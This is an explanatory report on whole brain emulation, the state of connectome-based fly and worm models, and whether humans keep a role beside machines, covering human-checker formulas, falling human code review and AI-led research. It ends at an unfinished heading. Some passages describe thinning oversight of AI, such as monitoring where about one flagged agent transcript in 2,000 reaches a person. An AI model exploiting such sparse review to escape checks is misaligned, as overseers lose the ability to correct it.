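# Whether human-machine partnership stays balanced once machines emulate human minds

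## What emulating a human mind means, and how far it has come

In a human-machine partnership, people and machines share a job because each does some part of it better than the other. For example, a pharmacist uses software that holds every known drug interaction, while she notices that a customer has misunderstood the dose. Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would unsettle such partnerships. It would reproduce the function of a particular brain in software by modelling the brain's parts and the connections between them. A good enough emulation of the pharmacist could both look up interactions and notice such misunderstandings. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but economists, philosophers and futurists have argued for more than thirty years about whether emulated minds or the people around them would have more power.

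Whether a partnership is balanced depends on what you measure. This report measures the balance of influence, meaning how far each side can shape outcomes, which has four parts. The most obvious is usefulness in work. A translator who corrects machine drafts can bargain over her fee as long as clients refuse to take uncorrected drafts. Wealth gives influence even to people who don't work. A retired man with shares in the translation agency, for example, collects dividends and votes at its annual meeting. Legal and political standing lets a tenant sue his landlord and vote for a council that caps rents, while the software that screens tenants can do neither. Force determines what happens when someone refuses to comply, as when bailiffs remove a tenant's furniture.

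One of the four can be present without the others. An enslaved field hand in Mississippi in 1850 was enormously useful but had none of the other three, so we cannot infer influence from usefulness alone.

### Emulation and imitation

People use "digital mind" for two different kinds of software. Brain emulation copies the mechanism of a brain, while behavioural imitation is trained to act or answer as people do, without copying the structure of any brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two using definitions from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A model simulates a system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. It emulates the system if it gives those outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

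Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could pick up the writer's style and opinions and convince a reader who knew her. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The difference arises because a diary holds far too little information to pin down the state of the brain behind it, so a great many brains could have produced the same pages.

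The "chosen level of detail" matters because nobody yet knows what level is enough to emulate a brain. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, compares this with emulating the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. An emulator reproduces the machine's instruction set and timing closely enough to run its old programs unmodified, and engineers know that this level is enough because they know how computers work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), proposes minimum requirements for brains, though a model could meet them all and still be a poor likeness. A "minimal brain emulation" must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts where one neuron signals to another), distinguish cell types, treat each neuron as at least a simple electrical unit and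 operate on the timescale at which neurons fire.

In this terminology, an emulated mind is a working human-level brain emulation, which other writers call an "upload" or "em". A biological human is a person who still thinks with a living brain.

### From living tissue to a running program

Brain emulation was largely theoretical when Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap, which set out what an emulation project would need to be able to do. Later writers have mostly refined that list. In a 2013 paper, which 80,000 Hours summarises in *Whole brain emulation*, Eth and colleagues name four technologies: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it.

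Researchers currently begin work before the scan, while the animal is alive. They record its neurons as it sees, decides and moves, either by inserting electrodes or by making neurons glow when active. With optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, they can also switch a cell on or off and watch the effect on others. The recordings supply values that the wiring alone doesn't determine, such as how readily a given neuron fires. Modellers later check the finished program against the same recordings.

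Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. To turn the photographs into a map, software follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct it where it has fused two cells or lost a branch halfway. This proofreading took 33 person-years for the initial version of FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026).

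The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. It records which neurons touch and at how many points, but not the strength of the signal at each contact, how long the signal takes or the electrical properties of the receiving cell. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, adds that the diagram omits how a contact changes with learning and how a chemical such as octopamine affects the system when a dose spreads through it. Newer methods recover some of the chemistry. Expansion microscopy, for instance, swells the tissue with a polymer until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, with molecular labels still in place.

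To run the map, a modeller has to add equations. The simplest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold the neuron fires, passes a signal on and resets. In the fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

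w(i,j) = c × s(j) × A(i,j)

where A(i,j) is the number of synapses in the map, s(j) is +1 or −1 according to whether neuron j excites or inhibits its targets, and c is one constant for the entire brain. Shiu and colleagues found c by trial and error, and they gave every neuron the same threshold and the same time constant. Only the counts come from measurement. Another program guessed the signs from the microscope images, and everything else is an assumption, which the modellers state openly.

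Scientists disagree about which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question "central, unresolved", and their list of candidates includes hormones, supporting cells that are not neurons, and slow chemical signals called neuromodulators. There is some hard evidence that wiring alone is not enough. Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on single neurons in the head of the roundworm *C. elegans* and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often travelled along routes that the wiring diagram does not predict, because neurons also released chemicals outside their synapses.

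### What software adds

A mind in software would have abilities that no living brain has, and most arguments about power start from one of these abilities. The economist Robin Hanson examined them early, in "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 article for the futurist magazine *Extropy*.

An emulated mind can be copied because a program's state is a set of stored numbers. Copying those numbers to a second computer while the first keeps running produces two minds with identical memories, which start to differ as soon as their experiences do. The copy doesn't need to grow up or study for a degree, so duplicating a trained contract lawyer costs only as much as the hardware. Hanson argued that wages would therefore fall towards the least that any willing copy would accept.

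An emulated mind on a faster computer would experience more time, so at 1,000 times human speed it would live through 1,000 days in one calendar day. Hanson's example was a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a brain about 260 times faster than ours, that would glow from the heat. He supposed that a brain model would need 10¹⁵ instructions per second at normal speed. Zanichelli and colleagues now put a human-scale model at about 10¹⁹ operations per second, with one to three petabytes of memory. The units differ slightly, but the newer estimate is roughly ten thousand times higher. A faster mind would need proportionally more computing power, which people could buy but which would be expensive early on.

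A backup is a saved state of an emulated mind. If an accident destroys the computer, someone can load the latest backup into a new one, and the mind loses only what has happened since. Hanson thought this would make people who could afford it nearly immortal. But he also saw that a thief who obtained one copy could make millions more and secretly put them to work as slaves, and the original might never find out.

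### How far brain emulation has come

The table gives the position in late 2025 for the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording from the living brain | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete | about half the neurons | zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80 percent of the brain | holding position in moving water |
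| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | most of the brain, without separating every cell | feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent | about a million neurons | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent | tiny samples in clinics | tests of computer capacity |

A complete wiring map has not been enough to simulate the worm, even though its nervous system is very small. Biologists published the map in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. The most advanced model that the survey describes, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the roughly 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour. No simulation of the worm yet includes its neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules. A separate group took a statistical approach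 and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could forecast neural activity about 20 seconds ahead, and the group estimated that forecasting nine times as far would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work. One public dataset covers more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish over two hours, at about one measurement per second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest cells. The dataset should become valuable once the same laboratories finish mapping that fish's wiring, because matched records of structure and activity from one individual are exceptionally rare.

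On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. In the company's video a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent behaviour accuracy. He did not explain what counted as accurate behaviour, and the technical account published two days later does not repeat the figure.

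That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. It describes connecting a 2024 brain model by Shiu, who now works for the company, to an existing body simulation with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A real fly's brain controls its body through more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain, but Eon reads only a few of them. Two cells steer, another sets forward speed, and a motor neuron extends the proboscis. Separate controllers, previously trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The team chose the link between neural activity and movement by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily", and describes the simulated vision as largely decorative for now.

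Critics focused on this link between the connectome and the body. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk, then a walking fly is very weak evidence that the wiring behind it is a fly's. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter that any random network might do as well. The outlet describes Eon's training method as reinforcement learning, while Eon's own post describes it as imitation, but the objection holds either way. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation and has no obvious reason to belittle it, argued that the connectome in the video acts as a switch for movements already built into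 the body. The foundation said a real test would compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's and check whether the model carries one individual's memories. Mineault wrote in September that "we have not uploaded flies", and Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the result "is not a full blown copy of a fly".

The upload claim fails, largely because of how the company itself describes what it built. The 2024 brain model underneath should be judged separately, because the evidence for it does not depend on the virtual body. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a fly does when it touches something sweet. The simulation also identified the cells in between. Experimenters then activated those cells in live flies, and Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that some predictions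 held and others did not. Wiring plainly carries information about simple reflexes. But a fly's wiring is largely the same from one fly to the next, while learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex, so it would be rash to expect the same method to work as well on people.

No one has yet fully mapped a mouse or human brain. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, reported that Eon intends to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That is hard to reconcile with the optimistic estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, where an author of the 2025 survey estimates that recent advances have opened a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Even then, the map would only be the input to an emulation. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that the same mapping would take up to 17 years, with proofreading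 alone costing $7–21 billion. The newer estimate works out to about $1.40 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

Recording brain activity may be a worse obstacle than money. Dead tissue can be imaged slowly, but a living brain has to be recorded in real time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Their strategy is to learn how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, then apply that rule to larger brains that nobody can record in full. Human emulation seems to depend on such a rule existing and holding across species. The survey's author at Asimov Press finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are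 we from a human brain simulation?* also says "likely a few decades away". Both forecasts come from people close to the work. By the survey's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, so one large investment could change the pace considerably.

### Imitation, and the order of arrival

Researchers have imitated behaviour without any of this, even in flies. Without tracing any neurons, Roman Vaxenburg and his colleagues at Janelia trained a network on recordings of how real flies walk and fly, then let it control a virtual body (Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*). The virtual fly moves very convincingly.

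The nearest human counterpart is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They took an existing language model and trained it further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Binz and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity correlated more closely with human brain scans after the training. This correlation falls well short of the shared causal dynamics that would make Centaur an emulation. Predicting choices in laboratory tasks is also narrower than doing what a person does all day. General-purpose language models come closer to that. They learned largely from human writing, and people already pay to use them for drafting,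 translation and programming.

Hanson had expected a different sequence. His article opens with an argument headed "If A.I. Is Hard", and the rest depends on that condition. He supposed that computers would match the brain's raw power long before anyone understood intelligence well enough to write it from scratch. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how small units of the brain behave without understanding the larger organisation. He argued that this would be enough to move a mind into a computer, just as old software can be ported to a new machine by programmers who know the language it was written in but little about how it works.

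So far the opposite has happened. Engineers have trained systems that show a good deal of intelligence without needing to understand it, while emulation has only reached an insect, and even that is disputed. In September 2026, within two days of the formal publication of a new map of the male fly's nervous system, a graduate student at Georgia Tech had the simulated fly flying in the game Minecraft, with help from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which reported this in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), took it as a sign that whole-brain emulation was coming within reach of hobbyists. Mineault was less impressed with that month's fly demonstrations. Of those whose code he could find, most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Either way, AI is now helping people build emulations, which Hanson's scenario did not allow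 for.

The order could still matter less than it seems, because much of Hanson's reasoning doesn't depend on the machines being made from brain scans. Anyone with the file and the hardware can copy a trained AI system. It can work faster than a person, its owner can restore it from a saved version, and adding another worker costs only as much as running another copy. Arguments that rest on copying, speed or cost therefore apply to both brain emulations and trained AI systems, provided the systems can do the work.

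Other parts of the argument don't automatically carry over from brain emulations to AI systems that learn to imitate people. 80,000 Hours notes that an emulation would probably start with the motives of the person it was copied from, but doubts they would survive in such an alien environment. A system that has learned to answer as people do might have very different motives, or none at all. The argument for rights carries over even less well. An emulated mind would remember being a citizen with a bank account and a marriage, and could ask what justified taking them away. An AI system that wasn't copied from a person has no earlier status to appeal to, so any case for its rights would need a different basis. The two also differ in who receives the pay. Hanson compared owning loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, while the uploads in his scenario earn wages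 and borrow money in their own names.

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulated mind would feel anything and whether it would be the same person as the one whose brain was copied. Andregg says that nobody knows what his virtual fly experiences, while Mineault is sure that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most arguments about power don't depend on settling these questions, because they require only that the software behave as a person would. An employer pays for the brief that a lawyer drafts, and a rival fears an army that obeys orders, whether or not the lawyer and the soldiers feel anything. Hanson argued in 1994 that an upload would have to act as if it felt, and that many people would believe it did. The questions do matter to someone deciding whether to upload, who has little reason to do it if the copy would be somebody else. They also matter for legal standing, since a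 court or a parliament may want to know whether an emulation is a conscious being that needs protection.

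## How long humans add something to joint work

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to become close partners, but only for a time. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking "in due course". Until then, he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. To estimate its length, he cited a group studying Air Force research, which thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Sixty-six years later, people still direct the machines, so the partnership has outlasted the estimate but remains within his wider range.

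Licklider had a specific reason to think the partnership would work. In 1957 he kept a log of his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent hours converting the data to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. A computer could do the converting, while people would set the goals, propose the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Licklider expected the gain to come from the differences between the partners. He took the word symbiosis from biology, where it means a close association of two dissimilar organisms, such as the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it.

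Licklider also described some big control systems of the 1950s in which the human operators mainly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, an arrangement he refused to call symbiosis. Modern figures on how much people still do may include such cases, since a person can stay in a joint system for years simply because nobody has finished automating her job.

### When a human checker helps

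Suppose a radiologist misses one tumour in ten, and so does a program that reads the same scans. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same tumour only once in a hundred cases. If they find the same tumours difficult, the second reading is worth much less. When each misses a share p, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + r p(1 − p)

If p is 0.1, this comes to 1 percent when r is 0, 5.5 percent when r is 0.5, and 10 percent when r is 1. In the last case, the second reader adds nothing, however skilled she is.

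Catching misses is only half of a checker's job, since she can also overrule an answer that was right. Say a machine is right in a share a of cases. A human checks its answers, correcting a share c of the wrong ones and spoiling a share w of the right ones. The accuracy of the pair is then a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c, which beats the machine alone only if

(1 − a)c > aw

For a machine that is 90 percent accurate, c must be more than nine times w. If a clerk checks 1,000 insurance claims assessed by such a machine, 100 of the assessments will be wrong. Suppose she corrects 40 of those but also spoils 5 percent of the 900 correct ones. She adds 45 new errors, so the file ends up with 105 errors instead of 100. At 99 percent accuracy, c must be more than ninety-nine times w. If she still corrects 40 percent of the errors, she fixes four claims, and five mistaken corrections among the other 990 would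 more than cancel that.

The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. A checker who catches one fatal overdose can be worth having even if she delays several harmless prescriptions. The condition also assumes that she checks every case. If the machine can flag its low-confidence cases, and is right in only 60 percent of them, a person who checks only those adds something as long as c is more than one and a half times w. Careful design can therefore keep a human useful well after the machine outperforms her on average, provided the flags reliably predict its mistakes.

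But her skill may not stay constant as the machine improves. The remaining errors will tend to be harder ones, which lowers c. After seeing a hundred correct answers in a row, she may also stop looking closely and approve everything. Both c and w then fall to zero, and her review has no effect on the results.

### What happened when people tried it

In chess, the period in which a human clearly strengthened a good program seems to have lasted about twenty years at most. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played a match the next year in which he and Veselin Topalov each consulted a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that their method of working with the computers had mattered more than chess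 strength. Chess programs have improved so much since then that a current one playing alone would almost certainly beat the 2005 winners. At the top of correspondence chess, where players may use engines, nearly every game is now a draw, which leaves very little room for a person to make a difference.

Chess is a narrow case with a clear winner. The broadest evidence on other tasks comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a preregistered meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They fixed their methods in advance, then pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence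 interval 0.07 to 0.39). Malone told MIT Sloan, his business school, that many people would have assumed the combination would be "quite a bit better".

The result depended on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54. In two of the experiments, the AI alone was 73 percent accurate. One asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, and Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, cites it as a warning about human supervisors. People alone scored 55 percent and the combination 69. If the participants corrected a third of the AI's mistakes, they must have spoiled about 18 percent of its correct answers. In the other experiment, people identified birds in photographs. They scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must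 have corrected at least 63 percent of its mistakes. To improve on the AI in either experiment, people had to correct a share of its mistakes (c) more than 2.7 times the share of its correct answers they spoiled (w), and only those identifying birds did so.

Nearly all of the systems behind these results are older than the language models people work with today. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses mainly in decision tasks and better results in creative tasks, though creative tasks made up only about a tenth of their effect sizes. If pairing continues to help where people outperform machines and hurt where machines outperform people, it will hurt in more tasks as machines overtake people.

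Most trials with programmers compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they test whether the machine helps the human but not whether the human helps the machine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists such experiments, in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. It also cites a similar 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower with AI.

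### Who still does what in software and AI research

Software development is a useful case to study because programmers keep detailed records of who wrote and who checked each change. They submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

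The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the tools may not account for all the rise. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a more cautious factor of 1.46. By the end, the company was labelling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

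Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which had tripled while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. People also said less when they did review. The share of pull requests on which human reviewers left comments fell from about 39 to about 21 percent, while the share they approved without comment stayed near half.

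The usual warning signs of worsening code didn't appear. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the human reviews had caught little, or the AI reviewers caught as much. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so it is too early to conclude that the missing reviews were worthless. Still, a company seems able to drop much of its human checking without immediate visible harm, and managers deciding whether to pay for that checking will notice this.

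Open-source projects show a similar drift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than any effect of AI itself. For "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the tools arrived, and later fell below 30 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

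For AI research, most of the figures come from the companies that sell the systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, its agents put in 3.1 working days for every day its researchers worked in mid-August. But the agents still needed a good deal of steering. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

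Anthropic reports a steeper change. By its own count, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* sets out, its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, which is the next and highest step on the scale Anthropic used. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI and starts at no AI involvement.

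METR, an outside organisation, has since examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, working between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated the pace of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Researchers were using the models mainly as assistants. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

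People remain important in this work partly because they are slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If people's share of a job takes a fifth of the time and machines do everything else instantly, the whole job goes at most five times faster. Being the bottleneck gives people a strong bargaining position, since nothing ships without them. It also gives their employer a strong reason to automate their part next. At the company that He and colleagues studied, within months AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were.

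### What an emulated partner would change

All of this concerns machines quite unlike us. Licklider did not discuss brain emulation, but if people and computers are useful to each other because they differ, as he argued, then a person adds less to a machine that works the way a person does.

A faithful emulation of a pharmacist would know the drugs she knows and misjudge the customers she misjudges, so r in the formula for two readers would be close to 1. It wouldn't be exactly 1, because lapses of attention are partly random, and she would catch some of the emulation's slips as a writer catches her own typos on a second reading. But she couldn't supply anything she had never learned, and a second copy could catch those slips too.

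The pharmacy could pair the emulation with a different pharmacist, which would restore some of the difference between the partners. Human teams already benefit from such differences. However, the benefit would come from her being another person, not from her having a living brain, so the pharmacy could get the same benefit by emulating her too. Biological humans might still be useful beside emulated minds, but they would lose the advantage of being a different kind of worker and would have to compete as individuals with individuals whom an employer can copy.

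In Licklider's division of labour, the computer supplies speed and memory and the human supplies judgement. An emulated mind connected to an ordinary computer would have all three, along with resources such as a drug database. Trained AI systems have taken over work unevenly, and much of the work left to people depends on noticing things the systems miss. A faithful emulation would be good at that work too.

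Faithful emulation is a demanding standard, and early emulations might not meet it. A crude emulation would make mistakes that the person it was copied from never made, and that person would be the obvious one to spot them. This would give biological humans another temporary role, lasting as long as the technology stayed crude, though how long that would be is unknown. Humans who were less capable than emulations wouldn't necessarily lose their work either, although their pay would depend on how cheaply minds could be copied. Some customers might always insist on a human.

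Local knowledge gives people a more secure role, at least for now. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for users of intermediate skill or better. Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. The company gives the example of an accountant who has never programmed in Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. These figures are again a company's own, and a model rated both the skill and the success. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in newer code and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in code from before 2022. That would fit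 the idea that old systems depend on things only long-serving staff know, though the newer code also used more modern technology, which may help explain the gap.

Knowing a particular workplace would probably give humans little advantage over emulations. An emulation of an accountant would start work already knowing her firm's month-end habits. She would come to know more than the copy only if she stayed in the job and it didn't, and an employer who had paid for the copy would presumably use it.

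A human partner can provide accountability without being better than the machine at anything. A pharmacist signs for a prescription so that a regulator knows whose licence to suspend if it harms someone, and the law could keep requiring a human signature however good machines became. But people could keep signing after they had stopped really checking the work. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Minds running much faster than ours would be even harder to supervise. An emulated pharmacist could also fear losing its licence, if the law let it hold one, so people would remain the only accountable partners only while the law reserved that role for them.

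Setting goals looks like the most secure human role. In Anthropic's sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Licklider thought people would supply the goals "at least in the early years", which suggests he saw even this role as temporary. Setting goals takes some skill, which an emulated mind would also have, but part of the role does not depend on skill. A woman who commissions a house decides how many bedrooms it has, although her architect knows far more about houses, because she is paying for it and will live there. A better architect would not take that decision from her, but losing her money or her title to the land would. An emulated architect, unlike a drafting program, might also want a house of its own.

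## Merging with machines, uploading to keep up, and succession

If a machine could think the way a person does, people would have few ways left to be useful beside it. Some futurists therefore want people to merge with machines instead of remaining separate partners. One of them is Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his warning that people who don't connect their brains to technology risk being "effectively useless, or like a pet". *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humanity could either merge with its machines or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is no longer needed once the computer is running.

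Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, expects people and machines to become one intelligence. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, wants people to move into software so that they can compete with AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, treats machines as humanity's heirs.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil's case rests on the capacity of computers doubling repeatedly while that of human brains stays the same. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, he put the human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world's machines at a millionth of that. He expected machines to match human capacity around 2030. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and link it to artificial intelligence in billions of places. People would then think faster and download knowledge, as machines can. He calls the result the Singularity, a merger so far-reaching that it would look like a break in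 history.

Kurzweil has changed his dates very little. In The Kurzweil Library's *Nonbiological intelligence will dominate* (2003), written after *Time* magazine asked him to look fifty years ahead, he says machine intelligence will be dominant by 2053. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the Singularity at 2045. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that engineers would largely master the software of intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with their technology before the end of the century. In the sequel to his 2005 book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects direct connections between brains and AI to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and he kept that date for the Singularity when Science Friday interviewed him about the sequel. The American Scholar's review of the sequel, *We Are the Borg*, quotes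 his forecast that by the late 2030s "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological". According to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he repeated the 2045 date at MIT in October 2025 and said that robots the size of molecules would connect brains to AI in the 2030s.

Sticking to a predicted date doesn't make it more likely to be right. In the Scientific American essay, Kurzweil also expected implants to improve people's memory and thinking during the 2020s, and no such implants are close. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that aims to get magnetically controlled particles into the brain through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice.

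Kurzweil thinks people who refuse to merge would hardly notice the Singularity, because machines would look after them as "transcendent servants", using a "very tiny fraction" of the machines' mental output. Biological humans would then have nothing to bargain with, even if they were comfortable. He doesn't explain why the merged majority would keep looking after them, although the small effort involved would help.

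Kurzweil denies that people who merge with machines would be on a separate side from them. Nautilus quotes his view that the AIs "will become part of us", so whatever they do, we will be doing it.

### Koene's balance of intelligence

Koene argues in *Embracing competitive developments* (2011) that selection acts on minds as it does on animals, so the most widespread intelligence will eventually be the kind that can adapt to many environments. Human brains evolved to pass on genes in one environment, the surface of the Earth. But people care more about the survival of their own ways of thinking and remembering, which could run on other hardware. Koene considers brain emulation the most conservative of six routes to such "substrate-independent minds", because it copies what a brain does without requiring anyone to improve on it first.

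He doubts that anyone can build a superintelligent AI that stays friendly forever. A machine that learns will change, so he thinks an unchangeable friendly purpose contradicts the rest of its design. He also considers the necessary global cooperation unrealistic. People already live alongside others of similar ability in what he calls a balance of intelligence, and he hopes emulation would let them establish a new balance that includes AI.

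Emulation alone probably wouldn't keep that balance for long. An emulated tax lawyer could run faster than the original and copy herself, but every copy would still reason as she did, while engineers went on improving AI. To keep up, she would have to alter her own mind. Koene welcomes this because software gives full access to a mind's workings, which allows cautious experiments. But he suspects that human intelligence is so finely tuned that most modifications could endanger its survival. His plan also needs emulation to arrive in time, and AI is far ahead of it. It does nothing for people who stay biological, who would have to compete with emulated minds as well as AI.

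### Moravec's heirs

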